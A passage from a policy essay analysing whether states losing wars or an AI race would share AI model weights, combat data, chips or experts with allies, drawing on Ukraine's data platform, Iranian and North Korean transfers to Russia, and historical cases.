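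Ukraine also wants political support. Mykhailo Fedorov, then deputy prime minister, told Reuters in August 2025 that the data were one of Ukraine's "cards" in building relations with its partners. He was apparently alluding to Donald Trump, who had told President Volodymyr Zelensky that February that Zelensky didn't have the cards. Fedorov said at the time that Ukraine was still "very careful" about sharing. In January 2026, as defence minister, he promised a system on which allies could train their software, according to Internazionale's *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI* (2026). He opened it on 12 March. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) links the decision to Ukraine's effort to keep its allies interested and funding it in the fifth year of the war.

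Steckler and Winter-Levy see this as a model for other middle powers, countries that cannot build the most advanced AI and depend on foreign providers who could switch it off. In their view, such a country should find something that the United States and China need and cannot easily produce. The need should also be continuous, because a country that sells its only asset once has nothing left to bargain with.

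They argue that Ukraine's ban on taking the videos away serves this purpose. Partners have to keep coming back, and because the war constantly produces new images, a partner that leaves will soon have outdated models. A single centre in the defence ministry controls access and can change the terms. Steckler and Winter-Levy don't think Ukraine could credibly threaten to cut off the United States, because it depends on that country far too much. It can only make the relationship harder to abandon.

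They accept that this leverage is limited, because battlefield data lose value as warfare changes, synthetic data are improving, and the United States and Israel have their own combat data. But they point out that American and Israeli data come largely from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents, and so cannot replace data on two large armies fighting with drones.

More seriously for a losing state, the arrangement works only while the supplier survives. If Ukraine collapsed, new images would stop arriving and its army would have no use for the licences. It would then gain nothing by keeping the archive closed, and might prefer to give an ally everything. According to UNIAN, the platform runs on a cloud service outside Ukraine, so the government could hand over the archive by changing the access rights, even if it had lost its own data centres. But the cloud company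 or its host country's government might also influence who got the data.

### Britain and Denmark join

Zelensky and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an AI partnership in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. According to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, Britain will get access to Avengers Labs, and British universities, researchers and technology companies will support Ukraine. One pilot project uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors to guard military bases. Another explores low-power AI chips for drones. Britain had also just agreed to let the missile maker MBDA release classified information so that Ukraine could assemble the long-range SCALP missile. The British announcement shows that each country was sharing secrets with the other, though it doesn't describe the missile information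 as given in return for the data.

The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine creates no legal obligations. It states that each country keeps sovereignty over its data, and that the two will extend the results to trusted allies "by mutual agreement". This gives Ukraine some say, at least on paper, over where the technology goes next. Britain's experience with the 1944 memorandum on atomic research shows that such a promise may mean little once governments change.

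In September the British defence ministry invited up to twelve companies to apply. The first competition is for models that keep drones working when communications or satellite navigation fail. LB.ua reports that companies get access only after passing Ukrainian export controls. According to Livingstone, Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but had not let a foreign country use the training platform.

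Denmark joined on 18 November. Its Defence AI Centre can train its own models on the same terms, without direct access to the dataset. The two countries also plan a joint working group.

Ukraine kept opening the platform to allies after Zelensky dismissed Fedorov, the minister who started the policy, in July. Parliament confirmed Yevhen Khmara as his successor in August (Powers, 2026, *Parliament votes through Yevhen Khmara to succeed Fedorov as defense minister*). But the agreements with Britain and Denmark are weak evidence that data can win over a reluctant ally, because both countries already firmly supported Ukraine. Steckler and Winter-Levy describe Kyiv's immediate goal as keeping American military support.

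### Under pressure, but not losing

A state can be under pressure without losing. Ukraine's battlefield position had improved dramatically in the first half of 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Volodymyr Zelenskiy dismisses Ukraine's defence minister* (2026). By August it was struggling against more Russian ballistic missiles and slow Russian advances, according to Peleschuk and Dysa's *Zelensky faces fresh turmoil as Ukraine appoints new defence minister* (2026). Zelensky also faced weeks of protests over Fedorov's dismissal.

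None of this shows that the Ukrainian government expected defeat. It asked for software licences that would take months to become useful, much as Britain in 1940 asked for equipment that would take a year to arrive. Ukraine is therefore good evidence of what a weaker state shares to avoid losing, but this doesn't show what Ukraine would do with its archive if defeat were a week away.

### Iran sells Russia a drone and the means to make it

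Russia has relied on Iran and North Korea. It began attacking Ukraine with Iranian Shahed drones in autumn 2022. Iran first denied supplying them, then admitted in November that it had sent a small number, but said it had done so before the invasion. In 2023 the White House said that Iran was also helping Russia build a drone factory in Tatarstan. Leaked documents put the price at about $1.75 billion for 6,000 drones and the technology to make them, and suggest that Russia paid partly in gold.

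By August 2025 about 90% of the production steps took place in Russia, according to a Ukrainian intelligence source quoted by CNN. Russia had also changed the design and needed Iran much less. Iran's sale had left Russia with little reason to come back, which Ukraine tries to avoid with its own partners.

Russia has launched several Iranian satellites since 2022, and Iran confirmed in 2023 that it had received Russian Yak-130 training jets. Iranian officials also spoke of buying Su-35 fighters, but none were known to have arrived when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. The partnership treaty the two countries signed that January did not oblige either to defend the other. Russia condemned the attack but did not join the war.

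Western governments also accused Iran in September 2024 of sending Russia short-range ballistic missiles. Iran denied this. The missile transfer remains an allegation because the governments did not publish their intelligence, whereas wreckage of the drones has fallen all over Ukraine.

### What North Korea gets for shells and soldiers

Russia and North Korea both confirmed in April 2025 that North Korean soldiers had fought for Russia in the Kursk region. South Korean intelligence estimated that around 15,000 had been sent. North Korea's weapons shipments to Russia are also well documented, mainly by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which eleven governments set up after Russia ended the work of the UN's expert panel. The team estimated in a May 2025 report that North Korea had sent up to 9 million artillery shells and rockets and at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. The eleven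 governments all oppose North Korea's weapons programme, but their findings broadly match the missile debris found in Ukraine.

In return, according to the team, Russia supplied air-defence equipment, jammers and more than a million barrels of oil. It also gave North Korea data on how its missiles had performed in Ukraine, which helped improve their guidance. This transfer of data is the closest Russian equivalent to Ukraine's data sharing. North Korea could not have collected such data at home. Russia also benefited from the better guidance, because it was firing the missiles.

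Other Russian help to North Korea is less certain. Vladimir Putin said in September 2023 that Russia would help North Korea with satellites, and South Korean intelligence believes that Russian advice contributed to a successful launch that November. In 2025 the head of Ukraine's military intelligence claimed that Russia was helping North Korea produce Shahed-type drones. In March that year, North Korean state media showed Kim Jong Un inspecting AI-equipped attack drones, but it is not known whether they contained Russian technology. Iran and North Korea cooperated on missiles for decades, but there is little public evidence of new transfers between them since 2022.

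Russia was not facing defeat when it made these deals. It needed shells and soldiers quickly, and North Korea had both.

### Did Iran share more after its defeats?

Iran is closer to losing than Ukraine or Russia is. It has long supplied missiles, drones, parts and designs to armed groups, above all Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen. In late 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, and the fall of the Syrian government cut Iran's main land route to Lebanon. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and fought a larger war against it in 2026.

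Iran's supplies to its allies continued after the first of these wars. In July 2025 the US military announced that Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis had seized 750 tons of Iranian weapons bound for the group, including missiles and drone engines. Iran denied any involvement. The shipment may have been under way before the June war, so it is weak evidence of what Iran decided afterwards. In November the US Treasury said that Iran had sent Hezbollah more than $1 billion since January, mostly through money exchanges. The use of money probably reflects the loss of the supply route through Syria, because money can reach Lebanon in ways that missiles cannot.

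A change in what Iran could deliver explains these reports better than a change in what it was willing to give. They contain no evidence that Iran, after its losses, handed over a type of weapon it had previously withheld. Iran also needed its drones more urgently itself in 2026. According to Reuters, it launched so many Shaheds in the region that four Middle Eastern countries asked Ukraine to help shoot them down. Ukraine sent more than 200 service personnel there, according to CEPA, and Steckler and Winter-Levy write that Zelensky demanded money and technology from the Gulf countries in return.

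There is no confirmed public case of Russia or China giving Iran a frontier model or data for training military AI. UNIAN reports that Russia collects combat data for AI, but that outsiders do not know whether it shares the data with Iran, China or North Korea. In April 2025 the US State Department accused a Chinese satellite company of supporting Houthi attacks on American interests, reportedly by providing images. The company denied the accusation. Satellite images are useful for targeting but are not AI. Iran can download Chinese open-weight models without Beijing's permission.

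AI transfers are harder to detect than weapons transfers, so a lack of evidence for them is a weaker sign that they aren't happening. Investigators trace missiles and drones through wreckage, ships and serial numbers, but copying a model or dataset leaves none of these. Russia could have shared a good deal of software with Iran without outsiders noticing.

### Which motives appear?

States made most of these transfers to get help in return. Russia gave North Korea technology in partial exchange for shells and soldiers, and Ukraine gives access to data in exchange for software. Iran sold its drones mostly for money, although it probably also hoped for Russian aircraft and protection.

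Ukraine also shares its archive to keep allies, and the ban on downloads makes sense mainly for that reason. If Ukraine had only wanted better drone software, it could have given the archive to anyone willing to sign a licence. Russia's help may likewise keep North Korea interested in the alliance after the war, when Russia will need fewer shells.

Iran's support for armed groups is the clearest case of sharing to deny the enemy victory. The Houthis can keep attacking ships and Israel even while Iran is too weak to do so. But Iran armed such groups for decades before its recent defeats, so losing can't have given it the motive. None of these states is known to have published its military secrets so that the enemy would gain less from winning.

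Ukraine also shares data more freely than weapons, much as Britain in 1940 shared the magnetron but kept its last fighter squadrons at home. While opening its data archive, Ukraine has clamped down on drone exports that lack government approval, as Steckler and Winter-Levy note. A losing state might likewise share an AI model even if it had no weapons to spare.

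## Could the recipient use what it was given?

By 1945 Japan had drawings of German jets but lacked the alloys and machine tools to build many of them. An ally that receives an AI model has a similar problem if it lacks the chips to run the model or the engineers to keep it working. Researchers call the ability to use outside technology "absorptive capacity". The amount a recipient needs depends on what the losing state hands over.

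### Six things to share

| What the state shares | Speed | Can it take it back? | What the enemy might notice | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Minutes | Yes, by closing the account | Unusual traffic | A connection and capable users |
| Model weights | Minutes to days | No | Very little | Chips, electricity and engineers |
| Methods and code | Seconds to send, months to use | No | Very little | Researchers and far more chips |
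| Experts | Days to months | Only if they agree to return | Travel and empty offices | A laboratory with chips |
| Chips | Weeks to months | Only if the recipient agrees | Shipments and new data centres | Power, cooling and spare parts |
| Data | Hours to weeks | No, once the recipient has a copy | Very little | People who can train models on it |

Hosted access requires the least of a recipient, because even a country without a single AI chip can start using the model the same day. But every request from the ally takes up chips that the owner's own forces might want. Methods and code require the most of a recipient because, although the files are tiny, only a country that can already train large models gets much out of them.

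Data can take longer to send than a model. If an hour of combat video takes up one gigabyte, a million hours would take about nine days to send at 10 gigabits per second. Five million labelled images, the number on Ukraine's platform, would take a little over an hour at the same speed if each were one megabyte.

Chips and experts are the only things on the list that the giver loses by passing them on. Chips are also heavy, and a losing state probably could not move many in its last weeks. Smuggling into China gives an idea of how fast chips can be moved. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered the country illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an NVIDIA chip.) Most of the smuggling probably happened over two years, and it left traces in the trade statistics. China recorded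 $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Large numbers of chips can therefore cross borders against a superpower's wishes, but not quickly.

### Sending the weights

A trillion-parameter model that takes up one terabyte contains 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send it in 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes.

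Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. The file is only 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot stores most of the parameters in four bits, or half a byte, each. The same connection would carry it in about 21 minutes. If the war left only a 100-megabit-per-second connection, the transfer would take about 35 hours.

Real transfers are slower than this. According to NVIDIA's instructions, *Kimi-K3*, the download can take several hours and the first start tens of minutes more. A government with two days left could still finish in time, or send someone by plane with the files on a drive.

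### How many chips does one copy need?

A model runs fast only if its weights fit into the memory of the chips. The newest NVIDIA chips have 288 gigabytes each, so Kimi K3's weights alone fill more than five of them. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. AMD, whose competing chips have about as much memory, calculates that the weights take up two thirds of the memory on an eight-chip server. Each session at the maximum length of a million tokens (pieces of words) takes up another 5%, so at most six fit at once.

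*Kimi K3*, vLLM's guide to running the model with its open-source program, also gives eight chips as the minimum, and recommends several servers for real traffic. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, reports in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) that Moonshot advises using 64 or more.

A national effort would want many sessions at once. NVIDIA measured how many AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, one copy can serve at a reasonable speed. From its figures we can work out how many chips 1,000 agents would need:

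| Chip | Chips per copy in the test | Agents per copy | Copies for 1,000 agents | Chips for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 32 | 4 | 250 | 8,000 |
| GB200 | 16 | 7 | 143 | 2,288 |
| GB300 | 16 | 24 | 42 | 672 |

Part of the difference comes from software, because the GB300 set-up used a small helper model that guesses the next words in advance. Still, a recipient with older chips might need about ten times as many chips to do the same work.

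We can only guess how many agents a country would want. A cyber unit that searched foreign software for weaknesses might be satisfied with 1,000, while a national research programme might want 10,000, which would take about 6,700 GB300 chips or 80,000 H200s. Money is a minor obstacle to running 1,000 agents. *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives rental prices of $2.26 to $3.00 an hour for a chip closely related to the GB300, so the 672 chips needed would cost roughly $13 million to $18 million a year.

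A losing state could also give an ally a smaller model. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, has one trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them for each token, according to ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6*. The cloud company Lambda served 32 requests at once with it on a single NVIDIA server. Lambda's requests were much shorter than those in NVIDIA's test, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, an ally with few chips might well get more work out of the weaker model.

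### Who has enough chips?

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined, as of October 2025.

These numbers are far too low as totals, because they come from a list of known computing clusters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's capacity at about 2.8 million, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, by adding up legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and capacity rented abroad. Each country's share of the listed chips is probably more reliable. If the other G7 countries had the same share of all chips, they would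 have somewhat under a million H100-equivalents.

The larger American allies could run a model they received, though not always on computers their governments control. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports that Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each. Matching the memory of NVIDIA's 32 H200s would take 48 of these chips, so the whole machine could hold about 113 copies of Kimi K3 and serve roughly 450 agents. That would be enough for a serious cyber programme, but the universities and start-ups that now use the machine would have to stop their work.

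Russia is a more doubtful recipient. The state-owned bank Sberbank runs its GigaChat models on a mix of stockpiled Western chips, Chinese alternatives and Russian products that are not yet competitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. A manager at a Russian IT company told Computer Weekly that the departure of foreign suppliers had caused a serious shortage of computing capacity. Sberbank could almost certainly run some copies of a Chinese model, but only by taking chips from other uses. A Chinese government that wanted to help Russia with AI might therefore do more by sending chips than weights, especially since Russia can already download the open models.

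Many countries have almost no computing capacity for AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) projects that the ten largest national markets will have 93% of AI data-centre capacity by 2030. The study relies on publicly disclosed plans and probably understates China's capacity, but it is unlikely to have missed large data centres in dozens of poor countries. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a census of public cloud services that sorted countries into a "Compute North" able to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. Receiving model weights would help Compute South countries most, because they have the chips to run a model but could not have trained one. Compute Desert countries would need either hosted access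 or chips as well as weights.

The recipient could also rent computing power. Chinese companies do this, and ChinaTalk estimates that they use about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres. But five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the United States had just won the war or the race, the recipient would be asking American companies to run the losing state's model.

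### One model, not the next one

A recipient that has only the weights can use the model and adapt it with its own data, but it can't make the next generation. In Moonshot AI's own comparison in July 2026, Kimi K3 was close to the leading American models and ahead of them on some tests. By late November even its successor was well behind the best American model. A country that had received Kimi K3 in July and could not train models would have fallen further behind with each new release.

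How much a model's age matters depends on the task. An ally that will fight for another three months can use a three-month-old model to plan supplies or translate intercepted messages. The model would become outdated faster in cyber operations, because defenders with newer models can find and repair the weaknesses it would have exploited.

Making the next model takes far more resources. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025 and used about half for research and training. That half is about 150 times the computing power of Isambard-AI. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a leading training run cost about $500 million in 2025 and project that one in 2028 would cost $6.6 billion and need computers costing more than $20 billion. The projection only extends past growth rates, and they warn that such figures are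 unreliable. They add that a laboratory has to pay for many experiments and failed attempts besides the successful run.

They conclude that medium-sized countries should build frontier models together, since relying on other countries' open models would leave them behind and dependent. They are arguing for a particular project, and some of their objections to relying on open models would not apply to a gift from a losing state. For example, licences that forbid military use would hardly matter if the licensor wanted its ally to use the model in a war. But future supply would be a bigger problem than they describe, because a defeated laboratory would release no more models.

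Methods and code would help here, and they could also make the weights usable. Kimi K3 is an easy case because Moonshot designed it for others to run, and chipmakers published instructions for it. A secret model from a government laboratory might depend on private software and unusual chips, in which case the recipient would have to rewrite part of that software before the model worked. This can be done (vLLM's guide links to a version of Kimi K3 for Huawei's chips), but it takes specialists and time.

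### Can the model replace the missing experts?

German engineers had to travel to Japan to answer questions that the drawings left open. An AI model can answer questions itself, so it might be able to teach its new owner some of what the absent experts know.

There is some evidence that current models are good enough to help a recipient with AI research. PostTrainBench tests whether a model can improve a smaller one by training it further. Moonshot AI reports a score of 36.6 for Kimi K3, compared with 41.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 34.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On MLS-Bench-Lite, which also tests machine-learning skills, Kimi K3 scored 48.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 49.9. A model that anyone could download was about as good at this work as the best closed models it was compared with. But Moonshot ran many of these tests itself and used different supporting software for different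 models. Benchmarks also set the task and define success, while a new laboratory has to decide for itself which experiments are worth using its chips on. Knowing how to choose is a large part of experienced researchers' expertise.

Running a large model takes practical skill too. vLLM's instructions list dozens of settings that depend on the chips, the network and the kind of work, and warn that one combination on AMD chips can "corrupt output without an error". An inexperienced team could therefore act on wrong answers without noticing. Good engineers can handle this quickly. Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how the company offered the model to customers from the day of its release without any partnership with Moonshot. But the company already ran other large models, and a defence ministry that had never done so would probably need weeks or months. The ministry would also need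 engineers to get the new model running before it could advise them, although a smaller model could help them get started.

A recipient with skilled specialists might do more with an older model than a country without them could do with the newest one. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, which had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox and decades-old flaws in other software. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that within weeks, two security firms got comparable results by having several older open-weight models search the same code. The institute opposes restrictions on open models and uses the case to argue that capabilities spread even when a model does not. The firms may have had an easier task because Anthropic's model had already shown that the code had flaws to find. Still, they could combine weak models effectively because they understood software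 security.

At the frontier, people still seem hard to replace. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta struggled to catch up despite plenty of chips and data partly because it had too few leading researchers. Meta's own capable models evidently didn't make up for the shortage in 2025, though newer models might do more. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about recruitment. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers came from, or worked in, countries other than the United States and China. But many of these people presumably work in America now, and citations do not show who has recently trained a very large model.

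Institutions can also keep a country from using technology it already has. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames Russia's poor record on weak property rights, concentrated political power, sanctions and the emigration of specialists. He recalls that the historian Loren Graham told a Russian audience in 2016 that they wanted "the milk without the cow", meaning technology without the institutions that produce it. Kiselev's argument is mainly about companies and living standards. An intelligence service that wants a model for hacking doesn't need a healthy start-up market, but it needs to keep its specialists from leaving.

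### What the giver cannot undo

A losing state cannot recall weights it has sent, even if the war turns in its favour. Each additional recipient also raises the risk of a leak. If each of five recipients has an independent 10% chance of leaking a copy, the chance that at least one does is 41%.

The danger is greatest with partners that are only partly friendly. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) discusses this for the United States, which was leading rather than losing. People who favour tight control of American AI worry that states such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates are easier targets for Chinese spies than Washington's closest allies are. They also fear that the host country might itself take what is in an American data centre, and note that Saudi agents got sensitive information out of Twitter in 2014 and 2015. These are arguments about what could happen, and Winter-Levy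 also presents the opposing view that restrictions drive such countries towards China.

A leak to the enemy would do the most harm to a small country that was losing a war but had the better model. The enemy might have more chips than the intended ally, so it could put a copy to use faster.

Hosted access avoids most of this. The owner can watch how the ally uses the model, limit it to certain tasks and cut off access at any time. That control is also a weakness for the ally. In June 2026 a US export order made two of Anthropic's models unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute. The service would also end if the losing state lost its data centres, perhaps just when the ally had to fight alone, unless the state rented computers in a neutral country. But Winter-Levy reports that those who favour tight controls think a host government might seize such a data centre if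 it became valuable enough, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

A cautious government could combine the two methods. While its own data centres still worked, it could offer hosted access and send the ally an encrypted copy of the weights, then release the key only if it was about to lose the data centres. The government would keep control until it released the key, provided the encryption held. The key would be short enough to read out over the telephone. But the ally's engineers could not practise running the model until they had the key, so they would have to get it working during a collapse, perhaps with nobody left to answer their questions.

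## When is sharing likely, and what can the winner do about it?

A losing state might keep its model even if it could send it abroad in minutes. In the cases so far, some governments gave their secrets away, some refused, and much of what Germany finally sent to Japan sank on the way. Comparing these cases gives a rough idea of when a losing state shares, and therefore what the winner could do to prevent it.

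### The cases side by side

In the table, "desperation" means how close to defeat the giver seems to have thought it was. A "future threat" is a recipient the giver had reason to fear later. Most entries are judgements, and a historian could reasonably dispute several.

| Case | Giver's desperation | Common enemy? | Recipient a future threat? | Delivery possible? | Could the recipient use it? | Outcome |
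|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: weapons know-how to Soviet Russia, 1920s | Already defeated | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, after years | Shared |
| Poland: Enigma to Britain and France, 1939 | High | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| France: heavy water to Britain, June 1940 | Extreme | Yes | No | Yes | Only for research | Shared |
| France: fleet to Britain, June 1940 | Extreme | Yes, until the armistice | Partly | Yes | Yes | Withheld |
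| Britain: magnetron to the US, 1940 | High | Yes, though the US was neutral | No | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Britain: Enigma work to the US, 1940 | High | Yes, though the US was neutral | No, but it might leak | Yes | Yes | Withheld until 1941 |
| Germany: weapons and licences to Japan, 1941–42 | Low | Yes | As a competitor | Yes | Partly | Shared slowly, for payment |
| Germany: jets and engineers to Japan, 1944–45 | Extreme | Yes | No | Rarely | Hardly | Too late |
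| Germany: warning to Japan about its broken codes | Unclear | Yes | No, but it might leak | Yes | Yes | Withheld |
| Germany: anti-tank weapons to Finland, 1944 | High | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Shared, partly for a promise |
| France: nuclear help to Israel, from 1957 | Low at home | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Soviet Union: prototype bomb to China, 1959 | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
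| South Africa: finished bombs, around 1990 | High for the government | No recipient | – | Yes | – | Dismantled |
| Iraq: aircraft to Iran, 1991 | High | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, with foreign help | Stored, then kept by Iran |
| Russia: nuclear weapons technology, 1990s | High | No | Partly | Yes | Varied | Withheld by the state |
| Iran: weapons to the Houthis, 2025 | High | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Continued, no new type known |
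| Ukraine: combat data to allies, 2026 | Moderate | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Shared without downloads |

In all eleven cases where a state sent something, or tried to, it had at least partly the same enemy as the recipient. But four of the six states that held back also had an enemy in common with the possible recipient, so a common enemy isn't enough. Desperation is a weaker guide to whether a state shared. France, for example, sent its heavy water and kept its fleet in the same week. All six states that held back could have delivered, though this is partly because a state that can't deliver never has to refuse.

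### What the records leave out

We can't use the table to estimate how often losing states share, because historians find out about transfers far more easily than about refusals. Suppose 100 losing governments consider giving away a secret and 20 of them do. If historians learn of 90% of the transfers but only 20% of the refusals, they will find 18 transfers and 16 refusals. Losers will then seem to share slightly more than half the time, when the true figure is 20%.

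Some refusals in the table left records because of unusual later events, such as Britain's attack on the French fleet and China's decision to publicise the Soviet Union's broken promise. A government that quietly dropped the idea of sharing after one meeting would not appear. People also remember useful transfers better than useless ones. For example, far more people have heard of the magnetron than of the heavy water. Recipients therefore probably seem better at using what they get than they are.

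Some errors go the other way, because successful secret transfers that neither side ever disclosed are missing too. This gap matters more for AI than for jets, since copying a file leaves so little evidence.

Kroenig's nuclear data partly avoid the problem because they also count the states that did not share. But most of those states had no reason to share, so the data probably underestimate how often a state about to lose a war would do so. The table can still show which combinations of conditions have led a state to share, or to refuse, at least once.

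### Seven conditions

A losing state shares mainly with countries that have the same enemy. This claim has the best support because it holds both in the table and in Kroenig and Fuhrmann's much larger nuclear data. The best counterexample is the Soviet Union, which refused to give China the prototype bomb while both still regarded the United States as their main enemy. By then Soviet leaders had begun to worry more about China's future strength.

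States offer better terms as defeat gets closer. Germany haggled with Japan over licences in 1941 and gave them away in 1944. The best counterexample is France's fleet, which the government kept after it had already lost, to protect the territory it still held. Desperation also tends to arrive together with blockades and ruined factories, so the most willing giver may achieve the least. Some invented numbers illustrate this:

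| What the state shares, and when | Chance it is willing | Chance of delivery | Chance the recipient can use it in time | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon, early in the war | 20% | 90% | 80% | 14% |
| A weapon, midway | 50% | 60% | 60% | 18% |
| A weapon, in the last weeks | 90% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Model weights, in the last weeks | 90% | 90% | 40% | 32% |

The danger to the winner from the loser sharing a weapon peaks in the middle of the war and then almost disappears. Sharing model weights may be most dangerous at the very end, provided the loser still has a connection to send them over and the recipient has chips to run them.

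A loser is more willing to share if the recipient can help it before it is beaten. In return for sharing, Britain wanted the use of American factories in 1940, and Ukraine wants software and political support. France's transfer of heavy water to Britain is a clear counterexample, because Britain could no longer save France. A loser in its last days can expect little in return, so it may choose the recipient by quite different standards.

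Leaders who expect prison or death after defeat are more likely to give away what their country would prefer to keep. This has the weakest support of the seven because it rests on studies of how long wars last and how leaders lose office. Saddam Hussein had as much to fear from defeat as almost any leader in the table, but he sent his aircraft to Iran believing he would get them back.

Capabilities that are easy to carry or copy spread more readily than bulky ones. The heavy water fitted on one ship, but no available submarine could carry Japan's Tiger tank. The best counterexample is that Germany never warned Japan about its broken codes, although a short message would have been enough.

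A capability is more likely to spread once the state has lost control of its experts. In 1945, the victors divided up Germany's specialists without asking a German government, and some Russian scientists made contracts with Iran in the 1990s. But most of the scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey would not consider working for a hostile state, even years after the Soviet collapse.

Finally, a loser shares more freely when it has little retaliation to fear. Darlan's explanation for keeping the French fleet in port supports this. Iran is the best counterexample. It had good reason to fear another attack after June 2025, but according to the US Treasury it sent Hezbollah large sums that year. Iran may have thought it would be attacked again whether or not it sent the money.

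### China far behind the United States

If China fell far behind the United States and wanted to strengthen one country in particular, it would likely choose Russia, which borders China and has the same rival. Chips would help Russia most, but China would probably be short of them too and would have to weaken its own laboratories to share them. It might therefore send the weights of an unreleased model and leave Russia to find the computers to run it. Releasing the weights openly would reach more countries, but the Chinese government might stop its companies from publishing their strongest models if it feared misuse.

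Desperation is the least certain condition, because Beijing may never conclude that it has lost. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it wanted to develop its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind in chips. Bessent has an interest in saying so, but if he is right about the orders, China is giving up computing power now in the hope of becoming independent later. A government that expected to stay behind permanently would more likely buy every chip it could.

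### The United States far behind China

The United States has far more chips than China, so it would fall far behind mainly if China found much better methods or if something cut off America's supply of new chips. If it then shared its models, the likely recipients would be close allies such as Britain and Japan, which have data centres that could run them and already receive American intelligence. Washington would have less reason to worry about leaks to China once China had better models. But it would also have to persuade or order American companies to hand over their model weights, which are their most valuable property.

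Bessent said in May that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing only because the United States was ahead (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He did not think the two would be having the same discussions if China had the same lead. If American officials really expect a leading China to offer them nothing, they would also expect no reward for keeping their models from their allies, which would make sharing more likely.

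The biggest uncertainty is whether the recipients could help in time. Going by known computing clusters, the other G7 countries together have about 7% as many AI chips as the United States, so adding all their chips would hardly change the race. Allies could also contribute researchers, and the Netherlands could supply the machines that chip factories need, but these would take years to have much effect. By then, a leader that was using AI to speed up its own research might be too far ahead to catch.

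### A war over Taiwan

If Taiwan were losing a war with China, it would have more reason to share its knowledge of how to make chips than to share an AI model, since Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips. The likely recipients are the United States and Japan, where Taiwan's largest chipmaker already has factories. Thousands of engineers hold much of this knowledge, and a Chinese blockade would make it hard to evacuate them and their families.

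An American defeat near Taiwan would leave most data centres in the United States intact. Washington could give Japan, Australia and Taiwan hosted access from the first day of the war and would have little reason to hand over the weights. Japan is the most likely recipient because it has the most to fear from a Chinese victory.

If China were losing, it would probably turn to Russia. Trains and lorries could carry chips, drives and engineers there despite an American blockade, whereas Germany had to reach Japan by sea. Russia might hesitate to accept them if it wanted to stay out of the war. It is also unclear whether China's leaders would gamble rather than settle. Goemans argues that repressive autocracies usually prefer to settle, and he would presumably class China's government as one.

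For both superpowers, fear of retaliation is the least certain condition. The loser would probably keep its government, most of its territory and its nuclear weapons, so it would still have something to lose, like France in June 1940 and unlike Germany in April 1945. But its nuclear weapons would also limit how the winner could punish a transfer, so the loser might not take the winner's threats seriously.

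### Assurances and shared knowledge

The leading side could try to make losing less frightening by promising to share some of the benefits and not to exploit its lead, in return for the loser's promise not to pass its AI on. The obstacle is that each side may doubt the other will keep its promise, which is known as the commitment problem.

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) partly answer this question by modeling a leader and a laggard who build up knowledge over time. Progress depends partly on luck, some discoveries harm both sides, and whoever first develops "transformative" AI gains a great deal at the other's expense. In each period, either player can share some of its discoveries. Under certain conditions, they can agree that the laggard will stay out of the most dangerous research while the leader shares its other results.

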